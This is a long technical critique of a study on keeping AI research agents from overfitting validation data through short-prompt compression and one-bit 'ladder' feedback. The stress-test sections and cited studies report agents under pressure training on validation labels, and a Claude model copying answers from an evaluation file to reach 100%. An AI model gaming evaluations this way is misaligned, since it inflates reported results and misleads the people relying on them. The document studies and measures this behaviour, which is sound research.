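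A third example, a prompt for CIFAR-10, shows that the number of tokens can overstate the information in a prompt. It describes a small image network and gives the width of one layer as 4,096, which the reproducer could have worked out because the rest of the prompt implies an 8-by-8 grid with 64 channels (8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096). The prompt also rules out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) and a learning-rate schedule, which an expert might well have added because both usually help. The prompt probably comes from an early checkpoint, in which case these exclusions would hold the reproducer to the explorer's weaker recipe at that stage.

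### Shortening a language-model prompt to four tokens

To find out where compression fails, Bertran and colleagues took a WikiText-103 strategy with about 30 non-default choices and shortened its prompt in steps from 64 tokens to four. They gave each version to five reproducers and tested their models on the holdout set. Models produced from prompts of 16 tokens or more did as well as the explorer's, but those produced from eight tokens did much worse.

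The Amazon Science post gives the prompts on either side of this drop. The 16-token version is "QKn 12L768 Mu .1 R² b2M 4x", and the eight-token version is "12L768 Mu .1 R²". Both specify the network's size, the Muon optimizer with its learning rate, and squared activations. The shorter one omits the normalization inside attention, the two-million-token batch size and the fourfold width of the feed-forward blocks.

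The drop is good evidence that the reproducer needs the prompt. If Claude could have rebuilt the strategy from general knowledge, losing three details would have made no difference. The experiment does not show which detail mattered, because all three disappeared at the same step. The batch size and the normalization are likelier causes than the fourfold width, which is the usual choice and which the reproducers would probably have used anyway. Yet the 64-token prompt in the previous table also omits the batch size, and its reproducer still matched the explorer. Perhaps at that checkpoint the explorer was still using the starter code's batch size.

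The 16-token prompt names about seven of the 30 choices, so most of them didn't need to be included. The reproducers must have filled in the others in much the same way, or done equally well without them. Some of the missing choices may also have seemed to help only by chance, without ever improving the model.

One of the post's captions is somewhat too broad. It says that strategies "across eight datasets" fit into prompts of 16 to 32 tokens, but the 16-token result comes only from this language-modeling strategy. The tests on the other datasets used 32 and 64 tokens.

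### How many checkpoints passed

In the main experiment, a checkpoint passes if the explorer's validation score is no more than 5% better than the reproducer's. For accuracy, the relative gap is

(explorer's score − reproducer's score) / reproducer's score

and the subtraction is reversed for measures where lower is better. If the explorer reaches 94%, for instance, the reproducer needs at least 89.5%. A reproducer that beats the explorer always passes.

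The pass counts were the same for 64-token and 32-token prompts. The table also shows the holdout score of the explorer's first model and the average holdout score of three reproducers whose prompt contained no strategy.

| Dataset | Checkpoints passed | Explorer's first model | Empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 4 of 4 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| Folktables | 4 of 4 | 0.784 | 0.792 |
| SST-2 | 4 of 4 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
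| HH-RLHF | 4 of 4 | 0.672 | 0.679 |
| WikiText-103 | 5 of 5 | 1.182 | 1.190 |
| CIFAR-100 diffusion | 5 of 5 | 97.70 | 96.81 |
| ImageNet-1K | 5 of 7 | – | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 of 8 | – | not tested |

The total is 38 of 41, or 92.7%. Bertran and colleagues attribute the three failures to details missing from the short prompts. If the token limit were the cause, doubling it from 32 to 64 would probably have raised the count, but the count did not rise on either dataset. Each prompt went to only one reproducer, so a poor implementation or an unlucky training run could also have caused the failures.

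The 41 checkpoints also depend on one another, because later models in a search usually build on earlier ones. If a reproducer can follow the recipe at one checkpoint, it can probably follow a slightly improved version at the next. The evidence is therefore closer to eight independent cases, of which six passed completely and two in part.

On all eight datasets, the explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close together throughout the search, so there was little overfitting for the prompts to filter out. The experiment can therefore show that successful strategies have short descriptions, but it can't show by itself that the short descriptions prevented overfitting.

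### What an empty prompt would have scored

The empty prompt is a baseline for checking that the compressed prompts contain useful information. Without a strategy, the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first model, so the paper concludes that Claude's prior knowledge cannot explain the later improvements. Checking whether a reproducer with an empty prompt would have passed would also test the 5% pass mark.

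The paper does not give final scores for the searches used in output compression, but it does give final validation accuracies for the ladder runs, which used one-bit feedback. The two kinds of search ended at similar levels, with the ladder runs equal or slightly ahead on holdout data, so the ladder accuracies can substitute for the missing scores.

| Dataset | Empty prompt | Final ladder accuracy | Relative gap | Would the empty prompt pass? |
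|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 0.792 | 0.819 | 3.4% | Yes |
| SST-2 | 0.911 | 0.943 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Gene expression | 0.618 | 0.749 | 21.1% | No |

On Folktables and SST-2, the margin allowed for passing is larger than the explorer's total gain, so even its first model would have passed as a copy of its last. The calculation compares holdout scores with validation scores from different runs, but a small mismatch would not change the result. For the average empty-prompt reproducer to fail, the explorer would have needed an accuracy above 0.831 on Folktables or 0.956 on SST-2. Individual runs on Folktables varied, with a standard deviation of 0.014, so some might have narrowly failed.

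An empty prompt would also pass at the first checkpoint of each of the other four datasets where it was tested. With all eight checkpoints on Folktables and SST-2, that makes at least 12 of the 41 checkpoints where a pass probably gives no information about the prompt.

The first HH-RLHF checkpoint is an extreme case. A model that rates both answers as equally likely for every pair would have passed, because its log-loss of 0.693 is only 3% worse than the explorer's first score of 0.672.

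A 5% margin is particularly generous for language modeling, where useful gains are small. The overnight autoresearch run of 126 experiments improved its score by 2.8%, so under this 5% rule, a reproducer that trained the original model unchanged would have counted as reproducing the run's best result.

The gene-expression result is much stronger evidence, because the short prompts passed at every checkpoint, while an empty prompt fails by a wide margin at the level the explorer eventually reached. ImageNet is probably a demanding test too. It has no empty-prompt baseline, but accuracy rose from near 50% for its first ladder model to 66% for its last, a relative gap of about 30%. Five of its seven checkpoints passed. CIFAR-10 has no empty-prompt baseline either, so its seven passes are harder to judge. For WikiText-103, the drop between 16 and eight tokens is better evidence than the five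 passes, because it compares prompts directly and doesn't depend on the 5% rule.

The paper's plots are also more convincing than its pass rate, because they show the reproducers' scores on or slightly below the explorer's at nearly every checkpoint, often much closer than the rule requires. A better summary would give the share of the explorer's improvement that each reproducer recovered, with the empty prompt's score as 0% and the explorer's as 100%. On SST-2, a reproducer with an accuracy of 0.927 would then score 50%, whereas the present rule counts it as a full success.

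Differences in accuracy could also be judged against run-to-run variation. The three empty-prompt runs on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 0.001, so the three-point difference from the explorer's final accuracy is far too large to be chance. The short prompts may well have carried the information behind that difference, but a 5% margin is too wide to confirm it.

### Why a match does not certify the explorer's model

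Corollary 2 covers the reproducer's model because the reproducer got information about the validation set only from the prompt. The explorer built its own model after seeing up to several hundred scores, and there is no guarantee that any short prompt would produce the same model.

The pass mark allows a fair amount of overfitting. Suppose the explorer's model has a true accuracy of 90% but scores 94% on the validation set because the search exploited some of that set's chance features. The reproducer follows the sound part of the recipe and scores 90%. The relative gap is 4.4%, so the checkpoint passes even though the explorer's score is four points too high.

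An exact match would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't be proof. Two models can have the same validation score even if one has a good recipe and the other has a weaker recipe that happened to suit the validation examples. This is unlikely, though, when one model was built from a description of the other.

Anyone who needs the formal guarantee could use the reproducer's model instead, though this would require one more training run and the guarantee is very loose at these prompt lengths. For classification, comparing the two models' predictions on fresh examples also reveals more about the explorer's model, without any new labels. If the predictions differ on 1% of fresh examples, the models' true accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, because wherever the models agree they are both right or both wrong. Bertran and colleagues compare the two models' scores but do not report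 how often their predictions agree.

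## Telling the agent only whether a model improved

In input compression, explorers told only whether each model beat the best so far did at least as well on holdout data as explorers given full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, the explorer's own model also has a guarantee of at most 4.7 percentage points, much tighter than the 19.6 that a 32-token prompt gives for the reproducer's model.

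### The ladder mechanism, line by line

Before the run, the researchers fix two budgets: T, the number of models the explorer may submit, and K, the number of improvements it may make. Bertran and colleagues set T to 50 and K to 7 for every dataset. Their software stores the best model so far and its validation loss, which starts at infinity. Each round then has five steps:

1. The explorer trains a model, using the training set and the bits it has received so far.
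2. The software computes the model's validation loss and keeps the number secret.
3. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the software stores the new model as the best, adds one to the count of improvements and writes down a 1. Otherwise it writes down a 0.
4. The explorer receives that bit.
5. The run stops if the explorer has used up either budget.

Here is an invented run of six submissions:

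| Submission | Validation error | Best error so far | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 30.8% | 1 |
| 2 | 34.2% | 30.8% | 0 |
| 3 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 28.6% | 28.5% | 0 |
| 6 | 26.2% | 26.2% | 1 |

The explorer sees only the string 101001. The first bit is always 1, because any loss is lower than infinity. Submission 4 gets a 0 because a tie is not an improvement. Submission 5 missed by a tenth of a point and submission 2 by more than three, but the explorer cannot tell these failures apart.

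Autoresearch uses the same rule to decide whether to keep an edit, so an explorer can run its usual loop under the ladder mechanism. The explorer loses only the information about how large each success or failure was.

### The leaderboard version of 2015

The mechanism takes its name from the Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions like Kaggle's. Contestants there expect a score, so the Ladder publishes one, but it changes the published score only when a submission beats it by more than a fixed step. It rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of that step. With a step of three points, the invented run would produce a published error of 30% for the first five submissions and 27% for the sixth. Submission 3 would not change the published error, although it was better than submission 1.

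Blum and Hardt wanted the published score to stay close to the true loss of the best model submitted so far. They did not ask for an accurate score for every submission, because other researchers had shown that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models with n examples.

With a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error after k submissions is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For Kaggle's usual leaderboard, the error under attack grows like √(k/n). The Ladder's guaranteed limit on error is large in practice. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the best step gives a limit of about 18 points after 50 submissions, but this rises to only about 24 points after a million. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can achieve a smaller error than order √(log k/n), even if contestants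 choose all their models in advance. They left open how much the gap between this lower limit and the Ladder's upper limit can be narrowed.

Choosing the step is awkward in a real contest, so they also built a version that sets it automatically. A new submission must beat the previous best by at least the standard error of the difference between them, measured on the same examples. They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version, and only a few of the top ten entries moved, by a place or two. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest, but it could not have shown much about how well the Ladder protects against overfitting.

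### Stopping the majority-vote attack

To use the majority-vote attack on random labels, an attacker needs to know whether each guesser scored above or below 50%. Under the ladder mechanism, the attacker learns only whether a guesser beat all the earlier ones. The second guesser has about a 1/2 chance of doing so, the third 1/3, and so on. Among 500 guessers, the expected number of successes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500, or about 6.8. With 5,000 labels, a vote among seven winners would reach about 53% validation accuracy, compared with 60% when the attacker sees full scores.

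Blum and Hardt ran this modified attack, in which only the winners vote, against the automatic version of their Ladder. The published score stayed about as accurate as expected from the best of the same number of random guessers.

But an attacker who knows how the one-bit mechanism works can do much better. The attacker starts with one random guesser and uses an arbitrary rule to divide all possible examples into 500 groups, so that each contains about ten of the validation examples. The attacker then reverses the current model's answers on one group, submits the result, keeps the reversal only if the bit is 1, and does the same for the next group. Each bit now shows whether reversing that group helps. After all 500 groups, the model will score about 62% on the validation labels, which is more than the original attack achieved with full scores.

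The improvement budget prevents this. The first submission uses one of the seven improvements, so the run ends after six successful reversals. Together they add about 20 correct answers out of 5,000, a false gain of 0.4 points. The 2015 Ladder needs no such budget because reversing ten answers changes the score by at most 0.2 points, too little to exceed any reasonable step. Without a budget or a minimum step, one-bit feedback would be a weak defense in a long run.

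### Counting the runs that could have happened

The guarantee for the ladder mechanism is Corollary 3 in the Amazon paper. It applies Theorem 1, which needs a list of possible models that does not depend on the validation set. Bertran and colleagues construct the list as follows:

1. Fix the training set and every random choice the explorer will make. Its next submission then depends only on the bits it has received.
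2. Feed the explorer an arbitrary string of bits, whatever its models' real scores would have been. It will end with one particular best model. Finding out which one takes no validation data, so the models for all possible strings form a list fixed in advance.
3. To identify the model behind the j-th improvement, say at which submissions the first j improvements occurred. Put zeros in all later positions, because later feedback cannot change a model that the explorer has already submitted.
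4. The first submission always counts as an improvement. The other j − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining T − 1 submissions.

The j-th improvement can therefore arise from at most

Nⱼ = C(T − 1, j − 1)

strings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The third improvement in the invented run had C(5, 2) = 10 possible strings behind it.

Each possible improvement gets its own share δⱼ of the total probability of failure. Theorem 1 then gives a limit for each one:

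εⱼ = √( ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) / (2n) )

The study divides a 5% chance of failure equally among the seven improvements. For T = 50 and n = 5,000, the limits are:

| Improvement | Possible strings | Bits | Limit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 20.9 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 23.7 | 4.7 |

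The last count is the number of possible tickets in a lottery that draws six numbers from 49. All seven limits hold together with 95% confidence. The earlier limits are tighter because the explorer had learned less about the validation set by then.

Blum and Hardt proved their own guarantee with a similar count. Their list is longer because it must record the published score at each improvement as well as the position. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so a step of 0.1 allows only about ten improvements, and they need no separate limit on the number of improvements.

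A 32-token prompt can carry about 530 bits, 22 times as many as the 24 bits behind a seventh improvement. The prompt has to describe the recipe, including the parts that Claude would have chosen without any feedback. The 24 bits hold only what the validation set contributed, since the explorer supplies the rest, so the ladder count is much closer to what matters for overfitting. If the explorer had instead received 50 exact scores on 5,000 examples, the same method would give a limit of about 21 points on overfitting.

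Researchers must fix the budgets before the run, just as they must fix the token limit of a short prompt. If an explorer made four improvements in 20 submissions and the researcher then set T to 20 and K to 4, the limit for the fourth improvement would fall from 3.9 to 3.5 points. That lower limit would be invalid, because with a different validation set the same explorer might have made its fourth improvement at submission 40, and the shortened list does not contain the model it would have submitted there.

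### A narrower interval for accurate classifiers

Corollary 3 rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which has to allow for scores that vary as much as coin flips. When a classifier is right 94% of the time, its scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for a single right-or-wrong result, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

For classification, the paper replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one that uses this fact. Write p for the accuracy on the validation set and q for a possible true accuracy. The mismatch between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

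KL(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The interval contains every q for which n·KL(p‖q) is at most ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ). The list of strings and the shares of the failure probability stay the same.

On CIFAR-10, the final ladder model had a validation accuracy of 93.94%. For a seventh improvement, ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ) is 22.1, so KL is at most 22.1/5,000 = 0.0044. Solving for q gives a true accuracy between 91.4% and 95.9%, which is from 2.5 points below the measured value to 2.0 points above it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval of 4.7 points on either side. The KL interval extends further below the measured value than above it because a model with a true accuracy of 91% has more variable scores than one with 96%, so it could more easily have reached 93.94% by luck.

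The improvement is small when accuracy is far from 100%, as on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Improvements | Final validation accuracy | Limit with Hoeffding | Limit with the sharper form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 7 | 81.90% | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| Gene expression | 7 | 74.86% | 2.35 | 2.07 |
| SST-2 | 4 | 94.26% | 1.97 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-1K | 7 | 66.00% | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 93.94% | 4.70 | 2.50 |

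The limits are in percentage points, and the last column gives the wider side of each interval.

The Amazon Science post says that the one-bit version "comes with a rigorous mathematical guarantee", but the guarantee applies to only five of the eight tasks. The other three have losses that can exceed 1, so Corollary 2 doesn't apply to them directly either. In predicting human preferences, for instance, a model that is almost certain of the wrong answer can have an arbitrarily large loss on one example, so a few rare examples could make the true loss much worse than the validation loss. Language modeling has the further problem that neighboring tokens in an article are not independent draws.

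For human preferences, the researchers could easily fix part of the problem by also reporting how often the final model ranks the two answers correctly. That frequency lies between 0 and 1, and the list of possible models doesn't depend on which quantity is measured. Corollary 3 would therefore cover it even though the explorer's feedback came from a different loss.

### How the explorers performed

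Bertran and colleagues ran explorers three times on each dataset with full scores and three times with the ladder mechanism. On all eight datasets, the explorers using the ladder did as well as or slightly better on the holdout than those with full scores.

Three runs are enough to rule out a large loss from withholding the scores, but too few to establish that the ladder explorers were better, and the paper reports no significance test. The paper also doesn't make clear how long the full-score runs in this comparison were. It describes the two conditions as otherwise identical, but elsewhere it reports full-score searches of several hundred rounds, while the ladder runs behind the guarantees stopped after at most 50 submissions. If the full-score explorers had many more attempts, the ladder result is more impressive. If they also stopped by 50, the comparison covers much shorter searches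 than those that make adaptive reuse a concern.

On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The paper describes these gaps as "well inside" the guaranteed limits. This overstates the margin for the largest gap, since none of the limits exceeds 2.5 points.

A gap of 1.9 points is also hard to explain by an unlucky split of the data. For a model chosen without looking at either set, the difference in accuracy between the sets would have a standard deviation of less than half a point at the final accuracy for each of the five tasks. The standard deviation could approach one point for an early, less accurate CIFAR-10 model. Unless the largest gap came from such a model, at least one ladder run probably overfitted a little, though by no more than the guarantee allows.

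The intervals are still narrow enough to confirm that the searches made real progress. This is especially useful on Folktables and SST-2, where the 5% pass mark for short prompts was too lenient to test anything. The first model in a run receives no feedback, so the ladder explorers' first models were probably about as good as those of the full-score explorers, whose first models had holdout accuracies of 78.4% on Folktables and 90.5% on SST-2. The first intervals would then end at about 79.0% and 91.2%. The final intervals start above them, at about 80.7% and 93.3%, so the improvement cannot all be luck, provided that SST-2's three sets are separate.

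Smaller steps remain uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the final interval is 4.5 points wide, which is too wide to confirm a late gain of one point. It would be better to bound the difference between two models' scores directly, because models from the same search tend to fail on the same examples, and subtracting their scores cancels much of the luck. Blum and Hardt relied on this cancellation for their automatic step.

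As with short prompts, the guarantee does not cover an explorer that saw full scores, even if it performs as well as one that did not. The guarantee requires running the search under the ladder mechanism, which on this evidence barely reduces performance.

### Why one bit was enough

Bertran and colleagues suggest that "much of the useful validation signal is coarse". In their view, the agent often chooses between quite different strategies, whose performance differs enough for a yes-or-no answer to reveal the difference.

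The idea is plausible because small differences in score are mostly noise. Suppose that exactly one of two CIFAR-10 models is right on 4% of images. The difference between their scores on 5,000 images then has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. If one model is truly better by a full point, it will almost always score higher. If it is better by only a tenth of a point, the worse model will score higher more than a third of the time. An exact score adds little in that case, and an agent that relied on it could be misled.

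*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) provides separate evidence on how much strategies differ. The language models Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, and the system completed 10,469 of these experiments in 27 days. Each design combined a backbone (an existing network that turns video frames into features) with an encoder that tracks how those features change over time. The agents also chose numerical settings such as the learning rate. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if the detector ranks every collision above every harmless clip.

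Li found that the combination of backbone and encoder accounted for 94% of the variance in performance. The largest difference was between backbones. The best 50 runs with V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, averaged 0.896, compared with 0.556 and 0.824 for two versions of DINOv3, a network trained on still images. All of the top 100 experiments used V-JEPA 2, and one bit of feedback, whether the model improved, would have been enough to discover its advantage.

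Li calculated the 94% figure from only 838 experiments in 12 groups, because software bugs had affected about 8,975 earlier ones. One bug made the system score models on a contaminated test set, and another made it ignore the agents' choice of loss function. The 12 groups varied greatly in size, and when Li drew ten experiments from each of 11 groups, the share fell to 50%. On a second collision dataset the share was 75%, but it came from only 31 experiments spread over many combinations, so part of it would appear by chance.

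The share also depends on how many bad designs the agents tried. Among the 2,039 experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. Once an agent has found the right backbone, the remaining differences are much smaller. The top three experiments scored 0.9245, 0.9206 and 0.9203 on a validation set of about 150 videos, which is far too few to separate them. Li reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between validation and test results, so validation scores helped identify better designs but often ranked them in the wrong order.

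Li's agents saw full scores on a leaderboard, so the study did not test whether they could have managed without them. The study supports the idea of giving a coarse signal early in a search, when the agent is choosing among very different designs. Other agents may spend less time on such choices. Li cites an earlier study, MLGym, which found that leading models mostly tune numerical settings.

The ladder experiment is an imperfect test of coarse feedback because the mechanism compares exact scores. It returns a 1 even when a model gets only one more example right than the previous best, so an explorer could make progress through many tiny improvements that a coarser comparison would miss.

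The improvement budget provides better evidence, because it allowed only six steps after the first model. If the ladder explorers started where the full-score explorers did, they gained an average of about three points per step on gene expression, more than one on SST-2, where they needed only three steps, and about 0.6 on Folktables. Even a gain of 0.6 points is easy to detect with Folktables' 50,000 validation examples. A direct test would require a minimum gain at each step, as the 2015 Ladder did, and raise that minimum until performance suffered.

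Explorers may also have managed without scores because they could score their own models. They had the whole training set, which on most tasks was larger than the validation set, and could set part of it aside to measure their models as precisely as they liked. The official bit would then only have confirmed a choice they had already made. This would not weaken the guarantee, since the training set contains no information about which validation examples the researchers drew. But one bit would have been enough because the explorers had other scores to work with. The paper does not report how often they did this, but it should be possible to tell from their code and reasoning logs.

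## Testing agents that are given the validation data

In the first two experiments the explorers overfitted very little, so there were hardly any false gains for a short prompt to filter out. Bertran and colleagues therefore ran a stress test that pushed explorers to overfit. Reproducers working from 128-token prompts matched none of the 38 checkpoints that had clearly overfitted. But those explorers had trained on validation examples that the reproducers did not have, which is enough to explain the failures at any prompt length.

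### The prediction

If the compression explanation is right, a reproducer given only a short prompt and the training set should reproduce an explorer's real improvement, but not any gain that comes from peculiarities of the validation examples.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Information about particular validation examples is too long to fit in a handful of tokens, and even if it did fit, the reproducer would have no validation data to use it on. Only the first reason concerns description length. The second would apply however long the prompt was, unless the prompt contained the validation data itself.

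The difference matters because cheating can take very few tokens to describe. "Also train on the validation set" is about half a dozen. A reproducer can't follow that advice because its workspace doesn't contain the validation files. Its instructions also say that if the strategy mentions using validation data, "you MUST ignore that part."

### How the researchers made agents overfit

In the stress test, the explorer's workspace contained the validation examples and their labels, which its code could load. Instead of neutral instructions, the explorer received a demand to maximize validation accuracy as the "SOLE OBJECTIVE". It also read that "past agents have achieved very strong results on this exact task" and that it should keep pushing.

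On five of the eight tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set:

| Dataset | Usual validation set | Stress-test validation set | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 50,000 | 5,000 | – |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 1,000 | Errors in 8% of training and validation labels |
| SST-2 | 20,000 | 5,000 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 200 | Errors in 10% of training and validation labels |
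| ImageNet-1K | 25,000 | 500 | Only 100 classes, with five validation images each |
| CIFAR-100 diffusion | 5,000 | 5,000 | – |
| HH-RLHF | 5,000 | 5,000 | – |
| WikiText-103 | 5 million tokens | 5 million tokens | – |

A small validation set is easier to memorize, and each memorized example is worth more. With 200 CIFAR-10 images, one more correct answer adds half a point of accuracy. Wrong labels increase the temptation, since a model that has learned to recognize cats will lose a point whenever the answer key calls a cat a truck. Memorizing the key is the only reliable way to get that point back. (The ordinary gene-expression data already had the same noise.)

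On every task, agents eventually trained on the validation data. Early in a run, the explorer's validation score, its holdout score and the reproducer's score were usually close. Once the explorer started using the validation examples, its validation score kept improving while its holdout score stalled or fell. The reproducer's score stayed near the holdout score.

This is cruder than adaptive overfitting. An agent that can read the answers doesn't need to learn anything from its scores.

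### What the 128-token prompts caught

The researchers examined 102 improvement checkpoints. They classed a checkpoint as overfitted if the explorer's validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than its holdout score. They counted the reproduction as failed if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's, the same margin they used for output compression.

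| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted (gap above 10%) | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Not overfitted (gap of 10% or less) | 6 | 58 | 64 |
| Total | 44 | 58 | 102 |

The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints, so its sensitivity was 100%. It correctly left 58 of the other 64 unflagged, so its specificity was 91%. Of the 44 checkpoints it flagged, 38 (86%) were overfitted.

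The Amazon Science post describes these as 38 of 102 "experimental runs", but the paper counts checkpoints, and one run produces several. An explorer that starts training on validation data will probably continue, so its later checkpoints will be overfitted too. The 38 cases may therefore come from far fewer decisions to cheat, and the percentages are less certain than they would be with 102 independent trials.

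The six false alarms are roughly what ordinary reproduction errors would produce. In output compression, where no agent was cheating, 3 of 41 checkpoints (7%) failed the same 5% test, compared with 9% here. Some of the six may also have been correct, because a checkpoint with a gap of 8% counts as not overfitted, but a reproducer that matched its true performance exactly would still fail the test.

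More than a third of the checkpoints in the stress test were overfitted. In everyday use fewer would be, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) gives a more ordinary rate of misconduct. In that study, agents repeatedly improved a program that predicts flight delays, and ten of the 312 runs in the main set, about 3%, broke the rules on using data. If blatant overfitting were that common, 1,000 checkpoints would include 32 overfitted ones. At the stress test's rates, the detector would catch all 32 and raise about 91 false alarms, so only about one alarm in four would be right.

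### Why the detector could hardly miss

The perfect sensitivity follows almost entirely from the two thresholds. If an explorer's model scores 96% on the validation set and 85% on the holdout, the relative gap is 13%. To match that validation score within 5%, a reproducer would need to score at least 91.4%. The reproducer has never seen the validation set, so its score there should be close to its true accuracy. To reach 91.4%, it would therefore have to build a model whose true accuracy is more than six points higher than the explorer's.

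More generally, write V for the explorer's validation accuracy, H for its holdout accuracy and R for the reproducer's validation accuracy. An overfitted checkpoint has V > 1.10·H, and a successful reproduction needs V ≤ 1.05·R. Both can hold only if

R > (1.10/1.05)·H ≈ 1.048·H

The detector therefore misses an overfitted checkpoint only when the reproducer scores almost 5% better than the explorer did on the holdout. That could happen if training on the validation set had badly damaged the explorer's model, or by chance if the validation set is very small. Otherwise the detector will catch the overfitting whether the prompt has 128 tokens or 10,000.

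A simpler experiment would probably have caught the same cases: deleting the validation files, removing the lines of the explorer's script that load them, and training again. The inflated score should still disappear, even though the script describes the strategy completely and has no token limit.

The theoretical bound is weak at these sizes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Corollary 2 limits overfitting from a 128-token prompt to 39 points for 5,000 validation examples. For CIFAR-10's 200 examples, the limit is above 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any amount of overfitting. The labels of 200 images in ten classes take about 664 bits, and 128 tokens can hold more than 2,100, so the compressor could have put all 200 labels in the prompt instead of a recipe.

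Bertran and colleagues present the stress test as an attempt to falsify their explanation. If reproducers had matched the inflated scores, the result could have embarrassed the researchers, but it would have pointed to a leak of validation data into the reproducer's workspace or into Claude itself. The test is therefore good evidence that the reproducers were isolated, but much weaker evidence that short descriptions keep ordinary agents from overfitting.

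### What a 10% threshold leaves out

Researchers rarely argue over gaps as large as the 10% threshold. Leaderboard positions often depend on one or two points. In the ladder runs on the classification tasks, the largest gap between validation and holdout accuracy was 1.9 points, so none of those runs would have come near the threshold.

A search could pass even if all its gains were false. The total improvement was less than 5% in each of three searches (Folktables, SST-2 and Karpathy's overnight autoresearch run), so none of them would have counted as overfitted even if the whole improvement had been luck.

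A model with a holdout accuracy above 90.9% cannot exceed the threshold of a 10% relative gap, because validation accuracy cannot exceed 100%. An SST-2 model that had memorized every validation label and was right on 94% of new reviews would have a gap of 6.4%. By the paper's rule it isn't overfitted, so if its reproducer scored 94%, the correct alarm would be counted as false.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) report an actual case of this in *Chasing the Public Score*. They gave coding agents a labeled evaluation file and repeatedly urged them to raise their score on it. On a Russian text-rewriting task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers from the file and scored 100%, compared with 97% on hidden data. This was plain cheating, but the relative gap was 3%, so neither threshold in the Amazon study would have detected it.

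Even major cases of inflated benchmark scores can be small on this scale. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on GSM1k, a careful re-creation of an existing benchmark, and treats the drop as clear evidence of inflated scores.

Lowering the thresholds isn't a simple fix, because honest reproductions also vary. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the same agent on the same task repeatedly, two runs differed on average by 0.0147 in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. That is 2% of the typical score of about 0.74. Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' decisions. A reproducer makes fewer decisions than an agent running 40 experiments, but it still has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

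Averaging several reproducers would make smaller shortfalls detectable. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, averaging about eight gives an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shortfall at the usual 5% significance level. In the stress test, studying a few checkpoints this way would have been more informative than studying 102 at a coarse threshold.

### Access, prompting and sample size changed together

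The stress test differed from the ordinary runs in what the explorer could see, what it was told to do and, on most tasks, how many validation examples there were. The published counts combine all eight tasks, so they don't show how much each change contributed. Even on the three tasks that kept their usual validation sets, both the explorer's access and its prompt changed.

The wording of the instructions can change how often agents exploit the labels. Chen and colleagues kept the labeled evaluation file in the workspace and varied only the instructions, with 12 runs for each version. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels. That fell to nine when the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test, and to one when it forbade using them for training, tuning or direct prediction.

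The tone of the user's feedback also affected how soon agents exploited the labels. When the user politely asked for another clean improvement, agents first did so after an average of 19.7 rounds. When the user impatiently demanded a clear jump in the score, the average fell to 4.1 rounds. With abusive messages it was 12.2 rounds, so more pressure didn't always lead to earlier exploitation. The samples are small, but they suggest that the Amazon explorers might have cheated less often if they had received the same files with the neutral prompt.

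The most useful missing test of the compression explanation would combine an aggressive prompt with access to scores only. The explorer would be told to maximize its score on 200 validation images that it could not read, and it could submit hundreds of models. Any false gain would have to come from adaptive reuse of those images. On 200 images, the measured accuracy of a 90% accurate model has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so the best of 50 equally good models with independent errors would score almost five points above its true accuracy by chance.

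The researchers could then vary the length of the prompt. If short descriptions filter out false gains, some of those gains should survive in a long prompt, or in the explorer's complete script, and disappear as the prompt gets shorter. The true improvement should survive further compression. The stress test used only one length, 128 tokens, so it cannot show this pattern.

### When the detector would be useful

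In his post, Roth recommends compression as "a tool for catching overfitting when it does occur". The obvious alternative is to score the model on fresh data. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) makes an independently drawn test set its first rule, and the Amazon researchers used a holdout set to decide which of their checkpoints had overfitted. Anyone with such a set can measure overfitting directly instead of inferring it from compression.

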